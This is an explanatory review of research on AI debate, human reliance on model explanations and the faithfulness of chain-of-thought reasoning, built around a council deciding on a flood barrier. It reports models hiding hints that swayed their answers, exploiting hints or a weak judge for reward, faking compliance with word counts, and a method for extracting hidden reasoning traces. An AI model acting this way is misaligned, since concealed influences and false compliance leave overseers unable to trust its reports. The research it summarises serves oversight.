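Developers would like AI models to judge debates because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate on AI judges depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the case for the correct answer came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such order effect.

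To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Debate instead helped Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was given a false belief, raising its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions may have caused some of this, because they told judges to stay true to their assigned belief but also to revise it for a sufficiently strong reason.

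Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic about AI judges. When GPT-4o adopted the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, it was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. The two studies used different models, claims and instructions, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. A developer would have to test the model it planned to use as a judge.

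AI judges showed a different weakness when they discussed a debate with each other. Those who were outnumbered were more likely to change their answers, whether or not they were right. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave two of them one general belief and the third the opposite, and let them deliberate after the debate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

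Seeking consensus reduced accuracy most in panels where most judges started with the true general belief. Of these panels, 92.6% had the right answer after the debate, but only 81.9% still had it after seeking consensus. Minority judges who were right gave way somewhat more often than those who were wrong (26% compared with 18%). Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, but the difference was not significant after correction. The evidence that judges conformed to the majority is much stronger.

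Mixed panels did better. Discussion among seven judges drawn from five models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges who were wrong changed their minds more than twice as often as those who were right. The judges' instructions also gave them different demographic profiles, so the benefit could have come from the mixture of models, the profiles or both.

### What a written record can borrow from debate

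Debate seems to help people even when they can only read it, which matters because a deliberation protocol usually gives its reader a finished record. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who read a fixed transcript were as accurate as people who could question the debaters between rounds. Participants in the main debate experiment by Carro and colleagues also read fixed transcripts.

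A record also doesn't need two different models. Copies of one model played both sides in all three studies with successful AI debaters. However, each copy had a fixed side, argued to win, and replied to what the other had written. None of the experiments tested a single model that lists objections to its own answer and then dismisses them. The nearest comparison is the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which readers saw a separate case for each answer and did no better than with quotations alone. Recchia and colleagues also showed people arguments for both answers and found that this helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

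The experiments don't isolate the effect of rebuttals. Rebuttals didn't help when Parrish and colleagues added them, and the later studies that found a benefit also changed the questions, the debaters and the judge's access to evidence. Researchers could test this easily by giving readers the same debate with and without the rebuttals.

The results do support some modest rules for a protocol that shows both sides. Each side should include quotations that the reader can verify, since these helped even when the arguments didn't. The two cases should also be similar in length and number of quotations, because readers lean towards the longer one. A model that writes a page in favour of the flood barrier and two lines against it may have met a requirement to state objections, but the difference in length also inclines the councillors towards the barrier, regardless of its merits.

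## Do people judge better when a single AI system lays out its reasoning?

In most deliberation protocols, one model answers the question and gives its reasons, without an opposing debater, and the reader decides whether to accept the answer. In several experiments, people with this kind of help were more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than the model, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. The usual cause was over-reliance, or accepting a model's answer when it is wrong.

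### People with a chatbot beat either alone

One of the earliest results, and the most encouraging, comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Participants could question an unreliable chatbot built by Anthropic however they liked before answering four-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from high-school to professional level. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to search.

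| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, answers combined by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |

The experiment was small, with 100 questions and four participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each, but excluded one person from each group who did better unaided than the model (84% and 89%). They wanted to study people who knew less than the model, but excluding the strongest participants also made it harder to see cases where the chatbot didn't help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers can't do. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the task.

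Access to the chatbot raised confidence more than accuracy. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When confidence in the combined vote was 99%, the vote was right 81% of the time.

Participants described some careful methods. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question, put each option to the chatbot as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation so that earlier replies wouldn't influence later ones. But these methods may not explain the result on the exam questions, where participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before right answers and 5.6 before wrong ones, and did best when they hadn't consulted the chatbot at all. A replication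 with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. Someone who scores 57% on four-choice questions could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If this person instead accepts the chatbot's answer to every unfamiliar question, and the chatbot is right on 57% of those (its accuracy when asked directly), the expected score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. Participants scored the same, so they could have reached that score without detecting any of the chatbot's mistakes. The message counts are weaker evidence, because people probably ask more about harder questions. But if the strategy explains the result, the benefit will disappear once the model knows everything the person knows.

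The story questions are harder to explain this way. Participants had no time to read the whole story, and the number of messages had no relation to accuracy, but they could ask the chatbot for a quotation and search the story for it. Voting also helped much more on stories than on exam questions, which suggests that participants made different mistakes rather than all copying the same wrong answers. The story task is therefore the better evidence that people can supervise a chatbot, because they could check what it wrote.

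### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues studied 192 people, choosing topics that participants would know little about and giving them the questioning methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. Participants still did worse than the model, GPT-3.5, did alone, and offering a bonus made no significant difference.

Each participant received one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, which gave the group 192 chances to catch a mistake. They got 72 of these questions right. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved entry errors, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information at all. In the remaining 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, participants noticed a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways. Recchia and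 colleagues note that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half the participants also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers before they began questioning it. These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. The arguments did make people more cautious, as the odds they gave to the model's answer rose about threefold on average if they had read the arguments and about fivefold if they hadn't.

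The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so someone needs to repeat it. Participants who saw both arguments had slightly worse Brier scores. This may be because the model was right on three out of four questions, so people who confidently accepted its answers scored better. A protocol that encourages reasonable doubt can look worse on this measure when the model is usually right.

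### Twenty minutes of research and a list of things to check

The second study comes closer to a deliberation protocol because the model also suggested how to check its answer. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, updated their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

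Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 that they might research, each marked high, medium or low priority. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the first wave of 67 people, those given the questions did significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). There was no significant difference in the second wave of 39, but by then Recchia and colleagues had added a $15 bonus for most right answers and changed the instructions. The second wave was also smaller, so it isn't clear what removed the effect.

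Researching the question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports an existing belief. The list didn't counteract this bias. People with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people without it when the answer was right, but just as far when it was wrong.

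Part of the problem was the list itself. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged whether each item on the list would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Only 39% of all items would, and only 55% of high-priority items. Every list contained at least one useful item, but participants had no reliable way to tell which it was. A model that misinterprets a question may also flag the wrong claims for checking. In the flood barrier example, a model that had left out discounting might have directed the councillors to check the supplier's quotation.

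Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any answer from GPT-4, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of their scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Reading the model's answer first may bring the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to the model's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues recruited this group separately rather than assigning people to it at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

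### Explanations that were convincing when wrong

Reading sources takes longer than reading an explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured what people gain from the extra time. In the study, 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages. Others saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. These explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

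People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was faster, taking about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the passages, but people's accuracy with it differed greatly depending on whether the explanation was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
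|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had seen only the claim. They spent about as long on these claims as on those with correct explanations, so the mistakes didn't slow them down. Adding the passages didn't help significantly, even though people took the time to read them. This suggests that protocols that attach sources to a finished argument may not help people judge it better. However, Si and colleagues had only 16 people for each format, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

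Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but made people less accurate when the original explanation was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in wins. ChatGPT argued for it by repeating several true facts about his career and then inventing the third-place ranking, when he actually ranked fifth. Readers who recognised the true facts had some reason to trust the ranking as well.

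Showing people several possible answers doesn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues, who found that decomposition made people worse at correcting a model, also tested a format in which Claude Sonnet gave up to three answers with a short rationale for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the list. In two of the datasets, when the list included the right answer but Sonnet preferred a wrong one, only 11% and 16% of people who picked a listed answer picked the right one. Shi and colleagues had shuffled the answers and hidden Sonnet's preference, so people weren't following a recommendation. They seem to have been convinced by the same wrong answer that Sonnet preferred.

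### When people can still add something

A review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise, helps explain why results differ so much. It covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI system to begin with, but usually did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. There was no average loss when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 were counted, and none of the experiments involved current models.

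Even when an AI system is more accurate than people overall, researchers can improve accuracy by finding the questions on which people are still better and leaving those to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

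The fact-checker's output looks a lot like the record of a deliberation protocol. It splits a sentence into factual claims, finds web pages, quotes from them, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues showed different parts of this output to separate groups of people and compared the groups' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

The group that saw the reasoning and verdicts was right on about 85% of the sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But it did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong. Search results and quotations without the reasoning or verdicts were the only format that raised accuracy when the fact-checker was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). This was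 also the only one of nine formats that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), although the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. Showing two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt.

Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people with the quotations judged the difficult sentences and the fact-checker handled the rest, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. This is strong evidence that people can improve on an AI system that is usually more accurate than they are. It is less clear how much the quotations contributed, because the comparison figure of 89.3% came from an earlier round and the raters were improving with practice.

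In a later round, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. A format that helps a beginner may therefore be useless or harmful to the same person later.

The method also leaves many mistakes unexamined. The published percentages imply that the fact-checker got about 236 sentences wrong, and that people never reviewed about 125 of these, more than half, because the fact-checker was too confident about them. Even a very good display could not have helped people correct those errors.

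### Giving reasons before seeing the model's

People who have already seen an answer may find it hard to judge the evidence independently. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, tested a system that asks people for their own reasons first. They had 153 participants predict whether applicants would get into a graduate programme in the United States. One group entered how much they thought each of an applicant's attributes, such as grades and recommendation letters, raised or lowered the chance of admission. The system then showed its own figures and discussed the differences with the participants.

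A second group made an overall prediction, saw the AI system's prediction and how much each attribute contributed to it, and could then revise their own. A third group worked without AI.

| Measure in Ma and colleagues' study | Discussion | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Final predictions that were right | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Wrong AI predictions that people accepted | 47% | 65% |
| Right AI predictions that people rejected | 32% | 29% |
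| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The difference in how often people rejected correct predictions was not significant, so discussion seems to have reduced over-reliance without causing much extra distrust. People in the explanation group were more confident than people working alone, but no more accurate.

However, Ma and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which the AI system was right only half the time, and encouraging people to ignore such a system does little harm. The discussion group was also not significantly more accurate than people who had no AI help and took a median of 23 seconds. Each participant judged only four cases. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might not carry over to a more accurate system, where the same independence could make people reject many good answers.

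The experiment also doesn't show that asking for a first answer is enough. The explanation group had given a prediction before seeing the AI system's, and Recchia and colleagues' participants had given a probability, yet both groups accepted many wrong answers. Only the discussion group committed to a view on each factor and then talked through the disagreements. Its members moved a median of 8.5% of the way from their first prediction to the AI system's, while the explanation group moved 54%. Ma and colleagues changed several things at once, so the benefit could have come from the individual reasons, the discussion or the extra time.

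Discussion exposed some problems, but not reliably. The AI system had learned from biased data to add 11 percentage points for applicants from the United States and subtract 4 for applicants from Asia. Although the display listed the effect of each attribute, only 15 of the 48 people in the discussion group identified bias in the system's opinions.

The system could also change its own view. It replaced its figure for an attribute with a weighted average:

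new figure = [(1 − *U*) × AI's figure + *S* × person's figure] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *U* is the model's uncertainty and *S* is a score for the strength of the person's argument. If both are 0.5, the new figure is halfway between the system's and the person's, so a system that had given good grades 10 points would move to 6 if the person argued for 2. Many participants liked this, but one wondered whether the system had really responded to the argument or was only programmed to give way. Readers have the same reason for doubt when a protocol records a revision after an objection.

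### Checks that the reader is able to make

A check is useful only if the reader can carry it out. In one question, Recchia and colleagues asked for the better of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in a single word. The first items on GPT-4's list were about what each word meant, which anyone could look up in a dictionary. The last was whether any nuances or idioms might affect the translation. A beginner can't answer that, and may take finding nothing wrong as confirmation that the translation is right.

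People can spot some wrong explanations without any expertise. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted its own verdict (41% of cases). But newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers can't depend on this check. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned to trust the chatbot more on single facts than on long chains of reasoning. With stories, they found it less helpful for questions of interpretation, such as what the message was, because it was more likely to invent details and no quotation could settle the answer.

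In the flood barrier example, a protocol could make the town's finance officer responsible for checking the discount rate and require that the councillors be told their checks don't cover it. It could also have the councillors look at the river records and estimate the flood risk themselves before they see the model's recommendation.

None of these experiments tested that combination. Shi and colleagues recommend further tests of two of its parts, showing evidence without a verdict and asking for a human judgement before giving advice. They say researchers should test both on answers the model gets wrong with high confidence. Jain and colleagues' raters never saw such answers. A councillor reading a confident but wrong recommendation would have little reason to look for the mistake.

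## Does the written justification match the reasoning behind the answer?

A record can pass every check its reader makes and still leave out why the model gave its answer. Suppose the council mentioned, when asking about the flood barrier, that the mayor had already promised to build it. The model chooses a discount rate of 3%, at which the barrier pays for itself, but at 4% it would not. Both rates are defensible and the arithmetic is right, so the councillors find nothing wrong. But if the model would have chosen 4% without the remark about the mayor, that remark decided the answer, and it isn't in the record.

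Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. A model can give a sound argument that it didn't use to reach its answer, and a faithful account can describe bad reasoning. Nobody can yet read a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the text, so researchers alter something, such as the prompt, and see how the answer and the text change.

### Planting a hint

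In the most common test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts their finding that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

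In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so length isn't a sign of candour. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

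Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for disclosure, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model had improved.

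How researchers count disclosures also matters. Young's second method searched the reasoning for telltale words, then used a panel of three AI judges only for cases where it found none.

| Hint in Young's study | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
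| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) uses disagreements like this to argue that a single faithfulness percentage can't be an objective property of a model.

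Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts suggest that models disclose social pressure less often than they disclose rule-breaking. This is a problem for the council, because a mayor's promise is social pressure. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that readily reports obviously bad advice may therefore seem more open than it is.

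### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Some researchers think these tests make models look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that reasoning that fails the hint test often counts as faithful by other measures, more than half the time in some models. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for answering, mentions of the hints rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Much of the apparent concealment may therefore come from tight limits on length.

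*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model performs many computations in parallel, so any step-by-step account of them in words must leave something out. Such an omission may make the account incomplete but not false. The online essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that models write the sentences in their reasoning because those sentences help them reach an answer. Mentioning a hint may not help, and training may also teach a model to leave it out. On this view, the hint often influences the reasoning as it develops, and the model doesn't simply invent reasons for a choice it has already made.

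This is a good objection to calling the model deceptive, but it doesn't help the councillors much. They need to know whether the mayor's promise was decisive, and they can't learn that from an account that omits the promise, whether to conceal it or to be brief.

Written reasoning that gives only partial information may be enough for developers who monitor many of a model's actions. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that the reasoning might contain enough for developers to monitor models in practice. METR, the research organisation that published it and evaluates AI models, still warns against taking everything in the reasoning at face value. A council making one decision has less room for error than a developer who can look for patterns across thousands of transcripts.

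### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A model can also write reasons that play no part in its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short after each sentence and asking the model for its answer at that point. If removing most of the reasoning left the answer unchanged, the answer was probably fixed before the model wrote the rest.

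Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case it was clearly using the written reasoning.

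How often the reasoning changed the model's answer varied widely across the eight sets of questions. It did so less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Without writing any reasoning, the model could correctly answer 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the written steps more in algebra. This doesn't fully explain the variation, because on a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning barely raised accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

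Two further checks tested whether the text helped the model in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't merely benefiting from extra computation while it wrote. Rewording the reasoning made little difference either, which suggests that the model hadn't encoded information in its choice of words.

Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. If this is because they can answer more questions without the written steps, a protocol faces a trade-off, since the models most likely to be right may depend least on the reasoning they write down. Lanham and colleagues point out, though, that reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer isn't necessarily false. A mathematician, for example, can guess a result and then prove it.

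The hint test and the corruption test detect different faults. A model may pass the corruption test because it relies on every line it writes, yet fail the hint test because it never mentions the hint that influenced those lines.

### Answering each part separately

Splitting a question into parts could make the record more faithful as well as easier to check. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They were motivated partly by Turpin and colleagues' finding that models sometimes justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

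One study compared three ways of writing out reasoning. In the first, the model reasoned step by step in ordinary prose. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single response. In the third, software sent each sub-question to the model in a separate context, so the model saw neither the original question nor anything the user had written around it. For example, to determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model separately answered when each band had formed (1996 and 2004). A user who hinted at the wrong answer would have had little influence on either date.

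| Measure in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions in one response | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Splitting a question into parts and handling them in separate contexts more than halved the damage from a user's wrong suggestion, and made the final answer depend much more on the recorded steps. These results are the main evidence that enforced decomposition changes more than the presentation of an answer. Accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with ordinary reasoning, but 2.1 points higher than when the model saw some examples and answered directly.

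The middle column matters most for protocol design because a protocol that has one model fill in all eight steps in a single reply resembles this version. Compared with ordinary reasoning, writing sub-questions in one response made the final answer more sensitive to the recorded steps, but it also made the model more vulnerable to the user's suggestion. To get the full benefit, the council's software would have to ask a fresh copy of the model for a suitable discount rate without mentioning the barrier or the mayor.

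Answering the sub-questions separately didn't entirely remove the influence of the suggested answer, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning. The model still chose the sub-questions and combined the answers, and it could ignore answers that didn't suit the conclusion it favoured. In another test, every example in the prompt had A as its correct answer, to see whether the model would start favouring A. This bias hardly affected any of the three methods, so the test couldn't show which one resisted it best.

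The experiment tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on four sets of questions. Current models reason at length before they answer, so someone should repeat the comparison on them before developers rely on its figures. Some of the lost accuracy may be avoidable, since the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question.

### What reaches the reader

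People who use commercial models often can't apply these tests to the reasoning because the provider withholds it. They may get a summary instead, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), by Panfilov and colleagues, describes a way to recover the hidden text. For Claude models, the hidden text was about five times as long as the summary.

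Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with recovered hidden reasoning on mathematics competition problems, using 18 examples from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6-Sol. In nine of the 18 Claude examples, the answer appeared in the hidden reasoning before its derivation. Panfilov and colleagues write that the artefacts they found are consistent with a less capable model summarising a more capable model's reasoning. The sample is small, but Henselmans and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a summary can be unfaithful to the reasoning it summarises.

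Sometimes a model gives no summary of its reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights with three kinds of prompt. The summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases respectively, even though the models had generated thousands of tokens of internal reasoning. The researchers considered the summaries too unreliable to score, so they scored only the final assessments.

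A model's final answer can omit information that appears in its reasoning. Young used a keyword search and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the answers were shorter and left out most of the reasoning, including mentions of the hint. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

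### Defending a moral verdict

Hint tests need a question with a right answer, or at least a way to recognise a wrong one. Henselmans and colleagues tried to examine justifications without either, using moral dilemmas that had no agreed solutions.

The procedure has four steps. First, the model gives a verdict, and the software separates the reasoning that came before the verdict from the justification the model presents to the reader. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. Philosophers have compiled standard critical questions for each type, and Claude adapts these to the dilemma. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely those consequences are. Third, the model answers the questions. Fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score this defence.

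Two AI judges scoring two texts from each of nine models on each of 200 dilemmas would give 7,200 scores. Of these, 400 were missing because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted and 22 because of technical failures, leaving 6,778. In 89.6% of cases, the judges agreed on whether a defence had failed. Only 18.2% of scores were failures, though, so two judges who flagged defences at random at that rate would still agree about 70% of the time. People settled the 352 disagreements but didn't check the cases where the judges agreed.

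Models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justification they gave afterwards. Across the eight models with readable reasoning or summaries, the reasoning scored higher on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where almost every defence got full marks. The differences were at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Part of this advantage may come from the set-up. A model defending its earlier reasoning had both that reasoning and the justification to work from, while a model defending its justification had only the justification. The reasoning was also usually longer, but length doesn't explain the pattern well, because Claude's reasoning summaries were shorter than its justifications and still did better. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models writing for a reader tend to leave out trade-offs and possible failures, the details that help an argument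 withstand questioning.

The type of argument changed between the reasoning and the justification on 20.5% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest share, and 42% for Llama 3.3, the highest. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, while arguments that weighed actions against values fell from 72% to 67%. Random classification errors by Claude could account for some of the mismatches, but they wouldn't double the share of one type of argument. A reader who saw only the justifications would therefore overestimate how often these models reasoned from consequences, unless Claude recognises such arguments more easily in polished prose.

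The study doesn't show that the earlier reasoning produced the verdict. It compares two texts, and for Claude and Gemini one was a provider's summary. It also treats some reasonable behaviour as weakness. Low-scoring defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", and models usually narrowed a claim under questioning instead of contradicting it. Only 144 of the 6,778 scores were for outright contradiction or abandonment of the original argument. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't distinguish an honest concession from an evasive one. A deliberation protocol has to make that distinction, since it is partly meant to get a model to change its answer when an objection is good.

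### A separate report on the model's own conduct

A model could also report its shortcuts in a document separate from its justification. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

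During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained from bad behaviour.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had complied. The first sentence marked "(12)" has 11 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had missed the word counts.

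OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those with no violation. The share of violations it didn't confess to therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them half the time, and 44% if it did so only 10% of the time. The first figure is probably closer, since the tasks were meant to produce many violations, but the average alone doesn't establish that.

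The method also worked when OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because confessing was an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a consistent cover story. Confessions also worked when the model answered without written reasoning, which would be useful for models whose reasoning nobody outside the company can see.

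OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did the training only on a small scale. Most missed confessions happened because the model was genuinely confused, for example when it didn't realise that it had made a mistake. Confessions would therefore be of limited use to the council. If the protocol included an instruction to ignore the mayor's promise, the confession would have to cover that instruction, but a model that hadn't noticed the promise's influence could honestly report that it had complied.

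### Judging the argument on its merits

One reply to these results is that the reader doesn't need to know why the model gave an answer, because a sound argument establishes its conclusion whatever caused the model to write it. People accept a correct proof even if the mathematician wrote it to embarrass a rival, and they can accept a model's proof for the same reason.

The reply works when the record contains everything the conclusion depends on and somebody can check the record. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a councillor can compare the barrier's price with the supplier's quotation. Sometimes software can also make the record faithful. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it, so the answer comes from the written steps. In the flood case, software could calculate the 13.9 million from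 the recorded figures this way, but it couldn't choose the discount rate.

Many recommendations depend on choices of that sort. There may be a respectable case for either 3% or 4%. Checking the argument shows that the model's choice is permissible, but not whether the model would have made the same choice if the mayor had opposed the barrier. The council can find out by asking the question again with the mayor's position reversed or removed. If the rate changes, the councillors should choose it themselves.

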